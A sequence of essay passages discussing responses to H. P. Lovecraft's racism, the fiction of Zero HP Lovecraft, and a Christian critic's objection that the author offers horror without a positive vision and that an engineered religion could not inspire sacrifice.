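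Loos thinks the usual responses to Lovecraft's racism all fail because they leave it unexamined, whether readers reject him altogether, make excuses for him, or defend the racism as part of his art. Loos prefers to face it and do something with it, as several novelists have done by retelling Lovecraft's stories from the monsters' side. The novelist China Miéville took a simpler approach, keeping his bust of Lovecraft but turning it to the wall so that he could say he was writing behind Lovecraft's back.

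An essay on H. P. Lovecraft in The Bulwark also refuses to separate the art from the artist, but its writer does not want the art banned or dropped from the canon. It quotes "The Horror at Red Hook", in which Lovecraft describes an immigrant district of Brooklyn as "a babel of sound and filth". The racism is part of the horror, because the reader is supposed to fear the district's residents. "The Gig Economy" also has a Babel, but money ruins its characters' speech, so on this point the story is easier to defend than some of H. P. Lovecraft's.

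Zero HP Lovecraft is harder to defend than H. P. Lovecraft, who died in 1937 and gains nothing from a new reader. Zero HP Lovecraft is alive and still posting, so a recommendation may bring him a subscriber.

### A Christian objection

Tarnmoor's own complaint is that the author offers horror and nothing to live by. He does not object to horror as such, and points out that G. K. Chesterton, who became a Catholic, subtitled a novel "A Nightmare" without thinking the nightmare was the whole truth. Zero HP Lovecraft has written that staying human in a technological society means embracing horror "to some degree", and Tarnmoor wants to know to what degree. He thinks the stories transfix readers and then leave them relieved to have finished.

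He blames a fascination with power. *Kraft* is German for power, so he reads the pseudonym as the name of a man dying for love of power. He thinks that to develop further as an artist, the author would need a positive vision of the human being that people could be loyal to and make real sacrifices for.

Tarnmoor doubts that the proposed new religion could supply this. Christianity grew partly because its martyrs felt they belonged to something larger than themselves. He finds it hard to imagine anyone dying for a faith that a programmer designed to repair society. At most, he says, a believer might sacrifice an online account and open another the next day. He recommends an old religion such as Christianity, because people have believed in it wholeheartedly before.

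That last argument is too strong, because it would also apply to early Christianity, whose first martyrs had no centuries of Christian example to reassure them. But Tarnmoor has found a real difficulty for a functionalist about religion. The early Christians died because they thought their faith was true, and a founder who recommends a religion for its good effects on society has not yet given anyone a reason to believe it is true.
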